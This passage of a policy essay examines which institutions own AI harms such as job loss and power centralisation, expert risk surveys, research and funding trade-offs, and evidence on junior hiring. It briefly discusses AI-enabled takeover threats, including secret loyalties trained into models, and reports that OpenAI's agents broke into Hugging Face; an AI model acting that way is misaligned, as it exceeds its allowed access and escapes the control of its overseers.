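These powers don't cover everything people mean by economic concentration. American antitrust law doesn't forbid a company from becoming very large by making a better product. More competition among AI suppliers wouldn't protect workers' leverage either. If ten companies sold models that could replace the imagined firm's staff, the price would fall and more firms would buy one. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario could therefore happen in a market that competition regulators would consider healthy. Amodei's worry about a small, rich group controlling policy is also a matter for tax, lobbying and campaign-finance law.

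Using AI to seize political control in a coup is already illegal. Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, courts can rule against the government, and Congress can withhold money or remove a president. But these safeguards all depend on people, whom Davidson and colleagues fear AI could replace.

No US civilian body seems to have the specific task of preventing an AI-enabled takeover. A Defense Department directive requires human judgment over the use of force by autonomous weapons, but the department can rewrite it. Jay Clayton, who heads the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, is responsible for "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*, but he answers to the president. Davidson and colleagues consider heads of state among the people most likely to attempt a takeover, so the body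 responsible for that risk would have to be independent of the executive, such as a committee of Congress or an auditor that reports to Congress.

### What AI companies propose

AI companies have become unusually active in planning for the job losses their products may cause. Anthropic's Economic Index tracks AI use across occupations, based on records of how people use its Claude models. According to Brookings, an OpenAI white paper describes a public wealth fund without endorsing specific proposals. The OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft are partners of RAISE US.

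The AI chipmaker Nvidia ran a task force on the future of work with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a policy group. SCSP's *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (2026) lists OpenAI's head of policy for the US and Canada alongside Raimondo. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026), the final report came out on 2 December and made 19 recommendations, ideally to be acted on within 12 to 24 months, on subjects from labour data to the distribution of gains.

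AI companies have information that governments lack. Anthropic can see within days whether accountants have begun handing whole tasks to Claude, while a national survey might take a year to show this. But Anthropic can't see whether an accountant then lost her job, and it has data only on its own customers. It admits that one company's data is incomplete.

The companies also have an interest in which findings people hear and which policies governments choose. In December 2025 *WIRED*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms, and that this had contributed to at least two members of its economic research team leaving. Even honest researchers can give a misleading picture if their employer decides which of their papers are published.

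Anthropic's proposals show that the conflict doesn't always lead to weak policy. The company calls for compulsory reporting by AI developers, including itself, which goes further than the voluntary reporting bill it supports. If unemployment reached around 10 per cent, it would accept government limits on how fast workers are displaced, provided the limits applied to every firm. It also says it is willing to pay its "fair share" of tax.

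The order of the measures is more convenient for Anthropic. At 5 per cent unemployment, public money would pay for most of them. Taxes on AI appear only in the highest tier, as possibilities that Anthropic isn't yet ready to recommend. Waiting may be justified, since an early tax could discourage useful products. But Anthropic would then face the largest bill only after unemployment had passed its historical peak, when the company might be much richer and better able to resist the taxes. Funding people's accounts with AI shares would give the public part of the gains, but it would also give millions of voters a reason to oppose any rule that lowered the share price.

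The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank with close ties to trade unions, starts with employers' duties instead. EPI's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* calls on Congress to regulate automated staffing decisions that could endanger workers, clients or the public. It also recommends stronger social insurance so that workers can afford to leave employers who use AI to exploit them. EPI has its own interests to defend, but they differ from those of AI companies. A government that took most of its advice from those companies would be less likely to hear about bad jobs that have not been automated.

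## Which harms lack a clear owner

Labour ministries, legislatures and competition regulators each deal with some of the harm from AI, but there may be harms that none of them deals with. Researchers have looked for neglected harms by asking experts who should be responsible and by checking which harms appear in laws and policies on AI. Their results give some reason to worry about concentration of power. But neither method can show that nobody is responsible for a harm, because that depends on what each body is required and able to do.

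### A survey of 272 experts

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), a team from MIT and the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 people from 37 countries who work on AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times without knowing who gave which answers. After the first round in September 2025, the experts saw how the others had answered and why, and could change their own answers in October and November. Of the original participants, 214 completed all three rounds.

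Experts in the survey assessed 24 risks. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was in the five years to late 2030. An expert who thought a risk would probably do moderate damage might put 60 points on the middle level and 5 on the highest. The experts did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new measures against AI risks, and again assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". A harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, caused more than $100 billion in financial loss, or had a comparably grave effect that is harder to measure, such as worldwide authoritarian lock-in.

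Even with pragmatic mitigation efforts, the experts gave an average probability of 11 per cent to a catastrophe from inequality and unemployment, and the same to one from power centralisation. Without those efforts, the average for power centralisation was 18 per cent. Only three risks scored higher after mitigation, at 12 per cent each: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm.

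Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so these figures come from only part of the panel: 66 claimed expertise in inequality and employment, and 80 in power centralisation. Panel members qualified through their work on AI risk, so they may know less about labour markets than labour economists do. Saeri and colleagues caution that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do.

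An average can also hide wide disagreement. If nine experts say 2 per cent and one says 92 per cent, the average is 11 per cent, though none of them gave a figure near that. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts differed sharply over how likely catastrophes were, and that power centralisation was among the risks they disagreed on most.

### When lost wages become a catastrophe

The $100 billion threshold makes the figure for unemployment hard to interpret. A single accident rarely costs that much. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill, one of the most expensive industrial accidents ever, cost BP roughly $65 billion. But lost wages across an economy would reach the threshold if about 1.7 million workers each lost $60,000.

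One of the experts made the same objection. The expert wrote that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 were out of work for a year, that would count as "catastrophic harm", even in a future where society as a whole was flourishing. Another expert treated the threshold as $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over the five years. On that reading, only about 330,000 workers earning $60,000, roughly one in 10,000 of the world's workers, would have to be out of work for all five years to reach the threshold.

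If every expert had taken the dollar figure literally, though, the average would probably have been much higher than 11 per cent. Many may have gone by the description beside it, "Economic collapse to global economic collapse". A loss of $100 billion, about a thousandth of the world's annual output, falls far short of that. So 11 per cent is alarming if the experts were thinking of economic collapse, but surprisingly low if they were adding up lost wages. The figure is good evidence that many specialists in AI risk take economic harm seriously, but it isn't a usable forecast of mass unemployment.

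The experts may also have erred the other way, by rating unemployment too low. Saeri and colleagues point out that people can more easily picture a security disaster reaching a given threshold than a gradual social change reaching it.

They argue that a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in five years would be "intolerable" under many existing risk-management frameworks, and cite guidelines from two US agencies that manage dams. That comparison works for risks that kill people but less well for lost wages, because the money some people lose may partly be saved by others.

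The dollar threshold matters less for power centralisation, where an expert could have had authoritarian rule in mind. But the survey defined that risk as the concentration of "power and resources" in certain groups, leading to unfairly distributed benefits and more inequality. So one expert might have been rating the chance of a dictatorship and another the chance that a few AI companies become extremely rich.

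### Whom the experts held responsible

The survey also asked how responsible each of seven groups was for addressing each risk. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of three things:

- *Obligation.* How far the group should lead efforts against the risk.
- *Capability.* How far it has the skills and resources to do so.
- *Causal influence.* How far it causes the harm or contributes to it.

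The experts gave a single rating for all three, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). The median for developers of general-purpose models was 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Governance actors, which include governments, regulators and standards bodies, got similarly high ratings for most risks. Affected stakeholders, such as employees subject to decisions made with AI, mostly got 2 or 3, though the experts considered this group and AI users the most vulnerable.

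A single rating doesn't show what an institution should do, because an expert could give two institutions the same rating for almost opposite reasons. The company that developed the imagined firm's model could get a 4 because it helped to cause the thousand layoffs, even though it doesn't run an unemployment scheme. A labour ministry could also get a 4 because it may be obliged and able to help, even though it did nothing to cause the layoffs.

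Some of the experts' comments on job loss depart from the general pattern. One wrote that solar cell makers should not have to answer for lost coal-mining jobs and that, similarly, call centre operators, not chatbot makers, should protect or retrain call centre workers. By that reasoning, the imagined firm is responsible, not its supplier. Another expert blamed cloud companies, which rent out the computers that AI runs on, for favouring big existing customers over small start-ups trying to use AI for good.

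In a comment on fraud, a third expert compared governance actors to judges. A judge is responsible for holding criminals to account, not for their crimes, and a regulator's job is likewise to make someone else deal with a risk. The comparison fits scams, because a regulator can order a bank to check suspicious payments. It fits unemployment less well, because governments usually run unemployment insurance themselves and have to pay claims even if no employer broke a rule.

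The survey's biggest limitation for deciding which institution should handle job loss is its category of governance actors. It puts a safety institute and a labour ministry in the same group, so a rating of 5 applies equally to both. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines the term as entities that create or enforce rules "for AI development, deployment and use". An office that pays unemployment benefits but makes no rules about AI doesn't clearly belong to that group or to any of the other six.

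In their discussion, Saeri and colleagues suggest that developers' safety teams can't fix problems that come from market structure and the distribution of income, and that these problems belong to competition policy, labour protections and wider governance. This is close to the general-institutions view, but it is their interpretation and can't be confirmed from the experts' ratings.

### Counting what AI documents mention

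Another way to look for neglected harms is to check which risks laws, standards and other official documents cover. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) keeps an archive of such documents about AI. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* uses a language model to classify about 1,000 of them, from a March 2026 copy of the archive, by the same 24 risks as the survey.

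The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that power centralisation and the "economic and cultural devaluation" of human effort are among the five risks that the fewest documents cover. The other three are AI welfare, environmental harm and risks from interactions between many AI systems. The most widely covered risks include security flaws, loss of privacy and lack of transparency.

The five least-covered risks do not clearly include job loss. One of them, "devaluation", mainly concerns AI that produces art, writing or code and so weakens the industries and customs that depend on people doing it. The map puts inequality and worse employment in a separate category, which is not among the five. Novelists whose books train a model that then competes with them would fit under devaluation, while the imagined firm's staff would fit under inequality and worse employment.

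The map also gives little support to the idea that rule-makers neglect the gravest risks. Of the five risks that the surveyed experts rated above 10 per cent after mitigation, two, power centralisation and environmental harm, are among the five least covered. Five risks picked at random from the 24 would include, on average, about one of the five least covered.

The classifications are rough. Before choosing a model for the pilot version, the researchers compared five models with six human reviewers on only six documents. The MIT team says the model tends to mark a document as covering a risk when it only contains governance language, which could help explain why "governance failure" is near the top of the list. Most of the documents are American. Many are proposals that never became law, so three failed privacy bills would outweigh one inequality statute in force.

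In a smaller exercise in 2026, one analyst scored 21 prominent instruments on 29 kinds of risk. An instrument got 0 if it did not mention a risk, 1 if it only mentioned it, 2 if it had specific provisions and 3 if it also had a way to enforce them. Economic and systemic risks averaged 0.30, the lowest of eight groups, while alignment and control averaged 1.04, the highest. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy scored 2.3 on alignment and control but 0.3 on economic risks, and Google DeepMind's equivalent framework scored 0 on economic risks.

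The analyst concluded that rules follow what institutions can already do. AI companies know how to test models, so their frameworks contain many tests. Job displacement would need labour ministries, schools and social safety nets to act together, and the analyst thought that the institutions for this did not yet exist "for AI-specific harms". The claim that rules follow existing abilities is plausible, but the claim about missing institutions assumes that they need to be specific to AI. A benefits office can pay someone who lost their job to AI without having any expertise in AI.

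### Why a low count doesn't prove a gap

CSET's archive is meant for documents that "directly and substantively" address AI. This criterion excludes most of the law on unemployment, tax and competition, including the antitrust law behind the ruling on Google's Gemini deals. The map could therefore show very low coverage of market power for a country even if its courts broke up AI monopolies every year.

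This problem is worse in the smaller exercise. The analyst chose the 21 instruments partly for their relevance to the most advanced AI, which excluded tax codes, no matter how much they did about inequality.

Low coverage in documents about AI is better evidence of a gap when the harm is new. Many countries have had unemployment insurance for generations, but no older body of law deals with a secret loyalty that someone has trained into a model. Existing laws on fraud or treason might apply once the model acted on that loyalty. If documents about AI don't cover this danger, it is less likely that anything else does.

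High coverage can also mislead, because a strategy containing the statement that AI must not worsen inequality would count as covering the risk even if nobody had a task or a budget for it. In the smaller exercise, only about 2 per cent of the combinations of instrument and broad risk group got a 3, which required enforcement. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* also records who must comply with each document, who enforces it and who monitors the results. A researcher could use it to find harms that appear in many documents but that no one polices, and then check whether a general institution already deals with them.

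### A test for a real gap

A harm lacks an owner if no single body has both the duty and the power to deal with it. A body has the duty if its remit requires it to act, and the power if it has the legal authority, money and staff to make a real difference. Unlike the survey's definition, this one leaves out causal influence, because a body can be responsible for dealing with a harm it didn't cause, as a fire brigade is for putting out fires it didn't start.

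The same body needs both the duty to address a harm and the power to do so, or at least a way to make another body act. When American chatbots displace workers in the Philippines, for example, the Philippine government has a duty to them but may be unable to tax most of the profits, while the US government can tax the profits but has no duty to the workers. The workers might get nothing from the gains, even though the duty and the power each belong to a government.

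The US Labor Department has accepted responsibility for job displacement but can't create a large new benefit, so its position is similar to the Philippine government's, though less severe.

Legislatures need special treatment in this test. Congress could help almost anyone if it chose to, so if power alone were enough, hardly any harm would lack an owner. But nobody can normally compel Congress to pass a law, so it has the power without an enforceable duty. Applied in this way to the United States, the test separates harms that people often discuss together:

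| Harm | Who has the duty | Whether they have the power | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An employee loses her income in a layoff | Federal and state governments, through Unemployment Insurance | Yes, for part of her pay and for a limited time | Partly owned |
| A graduate finds no first job because firms have stopped hiring juniors | Nobody has to replace the income | Congress could create a benefit | Gap |
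| An AI company shuts out rivals with exclusive deals | The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department | Yes, through the courts | Owned |
| An AI company dominates a market by making a better product | Nobody | Congress could change the law | Gap, if dominance is itself a harm |
| A president uses AI to replace officials who might refuse an illegal order | Apparently no civilian body has this specific task | Congress and the courts, as long as people still carry out their decisions | Gap |

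Power centralisation is probably the most serious gap. The experts in the survey were worried about it, few AI documents cover it, and the general institutions that would have to respond are weaker against it than against a monopoly or a wave of layoffs. Each piece of evidence is limited, but all three support the same conclusion. The case is weaker for job loss as a whole, because only part of it lacks a clear owner.

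It isn't always a mistake to leave a harm without an owner. For example, no public body has to restore the income of a designer who loses customers to a cheaper rival, and Mill would have thought that right. The test can identify harms that nobody is responsible for, but people still have to decide whether anybody should be responsible for them.

A harm without a clear owner is also different from a body doing its job badly. If a state has the duty and the money to pay unemployment claims but pays them three months late, the claimants need a better-run office. Giving the same duty to a second body could make things worse, because each could then blame the other. Saeri and colleagues similarly warn that responsibility shared among many groups can become "responsibility held by none".

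Some gaps don't need a specialist institution. If Congress extended unemployment benefits to people looking for a first job, the offices that already handle claims could run the scheme. Preventing a takeover is harder to assign to an existing institution. Whoever did it would have to be independent of the president, understand how someone could tamper with a model, and know which officials a government was replacing with AI.

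## Whether attention to one group of harms costs the other

Making someone responsible for the neglected harms would take money, staff and political attention. People who work on present harms often fear that talk of extinction uses these up. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who said that focusing on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now".

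People who work on catastrophic risks fear the opposite, that AI safety will do less to prevent extinction if it takes on jobs and inequality. Bristow and colleagues write that some of them compare work on present harms to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, said in 2023 that no other issue would matter once everyone was extinct.

Both fears depend on some resource being scarce, which is more plausible for some resources than for others. A voter can worry about her job and about extinction on the same day. An afternoon that a researcher spends on one subject is lost to the other, though more researchers can join. A donor has a fixed budget, but different donors may pay for each kind of work. A legislature has limited time, but it can cover both subjects in one bill, as Biden's 2023 executive order did.

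### What people worry about

The best evidence concerns public worry. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data so that they couldn't quietly change them to fit the results.

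Each experiment had four groups. Three each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about immediate harms such as bias, and the third about AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

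Headlines about extinction made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently make people less worried about immediate harms. In every group, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, and job losses were among the harms that concerned them most.

One result did point towards distraction. In the May experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After adjustment for the number of hypotheses, the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Hoes and Gilardi had 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so chance would produce three or four apparent effects at the 5 per cent level. In the larger June experiment, the rating rose by 0.11 points, which was also not significant.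 A rough calculation from the published figures puts the June effect between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a small distraction effect is still possible.

These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people worry less about other harms. They can't show what years of such headlines would do. Hoes and Gilardi also had some participants rank outcomes, but the article's results come from separate ratings, which didn't make participants choose between harms. Someone could rate both job loss and extinction eight out of ten but have time to attend a protest about only one of them. The article also doesn't report whether reading about immediate harms makes people care less about extinction, which is the effect that people who work on catastrophic risks fear.

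Public worry is also only one step in setting priorities, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out about the experiments. They do not show what happens to funding, expertise or regulators' attention. A few hundred officials and donors could change their priorities without any change in public opinion.

### What researchers publish

Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that most collaborations stay within safety or within ethics. By their keyword count, 2,874 papers were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about ethics and 609 were mixed.

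Roytburg and Miller also measured how often a chain of co-authors linked a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of such pairs were connected. When they kept the same network but assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was 21.5 per cent. The two groups are therefore somewhat further apart than chance would explain.

Their warning that the connection depends on a few people is less convincing. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors are on 88.1 per cent of the shortest routes between the two fields, but with random labels the figure is still 86.4 per cent. Nearly all of the dependence seems to come from how researchers collaborate in general.

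None of this shows that the fields compete. Dentists and geologists rarely write papers together, and neither group holds the other back. A better test is whether one field shrinks as the other grows. For *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by their titles and abstracts:

| | 2020 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety papers | 34 (0.5% of all papers) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
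| Ethics papers | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Safety and ethics together | 352 (5.1%) | 2,495 (12.4%) |
| Ethics papers that focus on race | 17 | 69 |

Safety grew very quickly, but ethics grew too. Most of the increase in safety's share was matched by a fall in the share of other machine learning research. The one sign of a loss is that the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2 per cent at the general machine learning and language conferences. Counting papers cannot rule out that ethics would have grown faster if safety had not attracted so many new researchers.

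Silva and Oduro were mainly interested in race. Of the 2,182 papers they classed as safety, eight mentioned race, six of those only in passing, and none named Black communities. They deliberately defined safety narrowly, to cover misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk, and usually classed work on social bias in language models as ethics. They acknowledge that this makes their finding that race research belongs to ethics "partly true by construction".

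To get round this, they used three measures that they say don't depend on how they classed a paper. But one of these, how often safety papers mention race, has the same problem, because the rules had already moved most papers about bias out of the safety group. Their measure of vocabulary is more persuasive. Only three of all 254 papers that focused on race described racial harm in the language of safety. Even papers showing that toxicity filters harm speakers of African American English, which is a failure of a safety tool, described the harm as an ethical one.

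Under the narrow definition, research on race grew at about the same rate as the rest of ethics research, but it accounted for almost none of the much faster growth in safety research. This matters if governments and donors decide what to support by looking for the word "safety".

The definition of safety also affects how large the field appears. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's for papers in both studies. The labels matched for 81 per cent of the ethics papers but only 27 per cent of the safety papers, mainly because Roytburg and Miller counted work on making models reliable as safety. A broader definition would include more of the older research, so the field's growth might look less dramatic.

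Job loss hardly appears in this evidence. The closest category in *Whose Safety?*, labour and data work, contains 58 of the 4,226 ethics papers. Some of the research most directly about catastrophes is just as rare, with 28 safety papers on deception, AI control, biological risk and tests for dangerous capabilities. Economists mostly publish elsewhere, as do many people who work on catastrophic risk. So papers from these conferences can show whether safety research displaced research on bias, but they offer little evidence on whether it displaced research on jobs.

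### Who pays for it

Attention to one group of harms could reduce funding for the other, because the same money can't be spent on both. Bristow and colleagues report that many people on the ethics side think existential risk takes funding from present harms, and that some people on the other side dispute that funding is imbalanced. Nobody seems to have published recent funding totals that would settle the dispute.

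The public figures don't show whether existential risk or AI-driven job loss has more money for research, because they cover different kinds of spending. Technology donors gave hundreds of millions of dollars to persuade institutions to take existential risk seriously, while RAISE US started with $500 million for education and training. A fair comparison would count research and advocacy on job loss separately from help for workers.

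The money for work on the two groups of harms also comes from different places. Futurism's *Unions Attack AI for Menacing Human Jobs* reports that the American Federation of Teachers received $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. There is no reason to think those companies would otherwise have spent the money on preventing extinction.

Trade-offs are most likely when work on different harms shares a budget. The AI companies that Lazar and Nelson criticised were reportedly spending more on safety while cutting the teams that dealt with current harms. This may have been a trade-off, though the companies might have cut those teams anyway to save money. The UK institute's decision to concentrate on security and leave out bias is a clearer trade-off, because its staff can't work on every subject.

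Some spending may help with both job loss and extinction risk. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute began an $8 million advertising campaign called "Protect What's Human". According to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, it was aimed at voters in five states where the institute said AI was already affecting the economy. The money helps with both problems if advertisements about jobs lead voters to support limits on the most capable systems. If voters only come to want better retraining, people worried about extinction have paid for a campaign that helps only with job loss.

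### What legislators have time for

Swoboda and colleagues examine the claim that talk of existential risk leads politicians to write laws for future systems and neglect present ones. They point out that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk and signed several on current problems such as deepfakes, and that Biden's executive order covered job displacement. They conclude that claims of distraction are largely unsupported, though they accept there may be some trade-offs. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but anyone can check the laws they cite.

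Later events in California also suggest that a legislature can address both subjects. Newsom signed SB 53, the law on catastrophic risk, in 2025, and a year later the state had a law against firing people by AI alone. But a list of laws leaves out the bills that legislators never had time to discuss, so anyone looking for a trade-off would have to check what committees dropped.

### What alliances ask for

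Concern about jobs could also bring more supporters to efforts to prevent catastrophes. The Future of Life Institute tried to appeal to people with either concern in the Statement on Superintelligence, which it organised in 2025. The statement lists human economic obsolescence alongside extinction among the concerns about AI that is far more capable than people. It calls for a ban on developing such AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement is evidence that the two concerns can go together, but not that including jobs added support, because a signature doesn't show which concern persuaded the signer.

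Polls don't settle this either. The AFL-CIO, a federation of American unions, surveyed more than 1,200 workers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026), 95 per cent wanted a person to make decisions about hiring, firing and pay, and 94 per cent wanted to know if AI was monitoring them. These figures show strong support for rights at work, but not whether the same workers would support testing AI for biological weapons risks.

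A more useful poll would ask the same people about both groups of harms. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) surveyed 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters about 18 risks, from economic to existential, and about how fast AI should progress. A larger survey could test whether people worried about jobs are more likely to support safety measures than people with similar politics who aren't. An experiment would be better still, because it could mention jobs to half of the participants and compare their answers with the other half's.

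Unions and safety groups have begun to work together. The signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, as well as the Future of Life Institute, Pause AI and ControlAI. ControlAI had narrowed its campaigns to extinction risk, so a group can apparently keep a narrow focus and still join a broad coalition. The conservative media figures Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck also signed, which is some evidence against the fear that mentioning jobs makes AI safety a left-wing cause.

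The coalition's demands go well beyond preventing extinction. Dawn reports that the declaration has 34 principles and calls for labels on AI-generated content, a ban on legal personhood for AI, and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. Liability might make a company more careful about catastrophes, but labels would do little to stop a model from escaping human control.

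A partner can also change the purpose of a demand. In April 2026 union leaders joined Senator Bernie Sanders to call for a pause on AI development until there were safety nets for displaced workers. The Future of Life Institute had also called for a pause in 2023, but so that developers could make their systems safer. Congress could meet the unions' condition by improving unemployment benefits, even if nobody had learned how to control a more capable model.

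Sanders later asked for something closer to what safety groups want. According to Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), he and Greg Casar announced plans in September for a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced research until the United States had strict safety rules. Casar also wants a tax on AI to pay for new jobs, so he evidently doesn't see AI safety and jobs as competing causes. But the announcement came soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the break-in may have influenced the two men more than unemployment did.

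Other people on the left are unlikely to join. Jacobin describes a dispute between those who take the risk of extinction seriously and those who dismiss warnings about it as "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates what AI can do and so helps the companies that sell it. The AFL-CIO's programme, which covers surveillance, discrimination and a say for workers, doesn't depend on either side being right.

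Whether an alliance helps depends on which demands survive the negotiations. Suppose a bill that requires tests for dangerous capabilities has a 20 per cent chance of passing. Adding worker protections and gaining union support raises its chance to 40 per cent, but legislators may remove the tests to get the rest through. The alliance makes the tests more likely to become law only if they would stay in the bill more than half the time. Unions take a similar risk, because legislators might keep the tests and remove the worker protections.

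Safety groups may also find it harder to stay out of party politics. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group Guardrails Action threatened politicians with "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations. Such pressure could lose votes in one party even as it wins them in the other.

### How to recognise a trade-off

Two groups compete when one loses something because the other gains. Groups that ignore each other can look like rivals, since rivals also rarely work together. Telling the difference requires comparing what happened to one group with what would probably have happened if the other had not gained.

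Grant records could show whether funding for one group of harms reduces funding for another. Suppose a foundation spends an extra $10 million on catastrophic risk and cuts its research on jobs by $4 million. If similar foundations that didn't change their priorities cut research on jobs by $1 million over the same period, the trade-off is about $3 million, or 30 cents for each extra dollar spent on catastrophic risk.

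To study the effect on research, it would help to track researchers' careers instead of counting papers. If many new safety researchers had previously worked on ethics or labour, safety would be drawing people away from those subjects. If most came from general machine learning, the fields would probably just be growing separately. To study public concern, researchers could survey the same people for a year or more and ask them to divide a fixed sum between the two kinds of harm. Unlike in Hoes and Gilardi's ratings, respondents would have to give less to one kind of harm to give more to the other.

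Researchers could use the Hugging Face break-in to test whether legislatures pay less attention to job loss when they pay more to loss of control. The break-in suddenly drew attention to loss of control, for reasons unrelated to the labour market. If hearings and bills on job loss then became less common than earlier trends would suggest, that would be evidence of a trade-off. If they followed those trends, the two subjects would seem largely independent, and if they became more common, concern about one may have helped the other. The US elections in November 2026 would complicate the comparison, so researchers should also look at countries without an election that year.

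## Whether existing institutions could cope with mass job loss

Governments designed unemployment insurance mainly for recessions, when most people who lose a job find another within months. Governments also raise much of their revenue by taxing work. If AI permanently replaced a large share of workers, more people would need help for longer while taxes on wages brought in less. Nobody knows whether that will happen, and economists still disagree about how many jobs AI has eliminated so far.

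### What the job figures can show

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. This shortfall comes mainly from weaker hiring. There is no similar shortfall among experienced workers, and total employment has kept growing.

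Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, for example. Adjusting for this halves the estimated fall in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed, from 18 percentage points to 9. Something other than AI, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic, may have hurt graduates. But the adjustment may also remove part of AI's real effect, since AI is good at much of what universities teach. The payroll company's clients also aren't typical. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in their records but only 2 in a large national survey.

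The falls are concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to do a task outright, and there is no similar pattern where people mostly use it for help with their own work. This is the best hint that AI is involved, because higher interest rates wouldn't obviously produce that difference.

Remote work is the main rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Beginners learn a lot from experienced colleagues nearby and are harder to supervise remotely, so firms whose staff work from home may prefer people who already know the job. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four English-speaking countries from 2017 to 2025. Occupations suited to remote work are largely the ones exposed to AI. When they tested each factor alone, high exposure to either predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior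 share of new hires. When they tested both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from chance. The timing also supports the remote work explanation. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming notes that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT.

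When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted their figures for remote work, the fall shrank only from 18 points to 15. They think their results differ from Lambert and Schindler's because the two teams used different data. The payroll gap also kept widening until mid-2026, after Lambert and Schindler's data end. Deming suggests that remote work split junior office jobs into routine digital tasks, which AI could then take over. If so, no statistical adjustment will neatly separate the effects of remote work from those of AI.

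Tucker's *You’re (not) Hired* uses government records, which avoid the problem of unusual clients. It finds that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 per cent over ten quarters in the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI. But hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release, perhaps too soon for AI to be the cause. Even ten months later, in September 2023, only 3.7 per cent of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*.

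NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 US firms, in which the biggest investors in AI had 12 per cent more entry-level staff two years after adopting it. This counts against the view that AI simply replaces entry-level workers, though fast-growing firms may buy more of everything, including AI.

*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) surveyed 1,435 German firms between June and August. Among firms that need entry-level staff, 31 per cent expected AI to reduce such hiring over the next two years, 5.5 per cent expected an increase and 63 per cent expected no effect. A quarter of firms expected to hire fewer experienced people because of AI. These figures are forecasts, and they measure the share of firms rather than the number of jobs affected. The survey included an experiment in which managers were randomly assigned to read about either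 simple or complex work. Those who read about complex work were less willing to use AI in place of a new employee, by about half a point on a five-point scale. The experiment can show that complexity affected their answers, but not what their firms will do.

AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some office jobs, but nobody has established by how much. The effect on the whole economy looks small. CBS News reported a Goldman Sachs estimate that over the past year AI had cut US payroll growth by about 16,000 jobs a month and raised unemployment by 0.1 percentage points. Job losses from AI have therefore been too small so far to show whether general institutions can handle mass job loss, and the best evidence comes from earlier shocks.

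### Two earlier shocks

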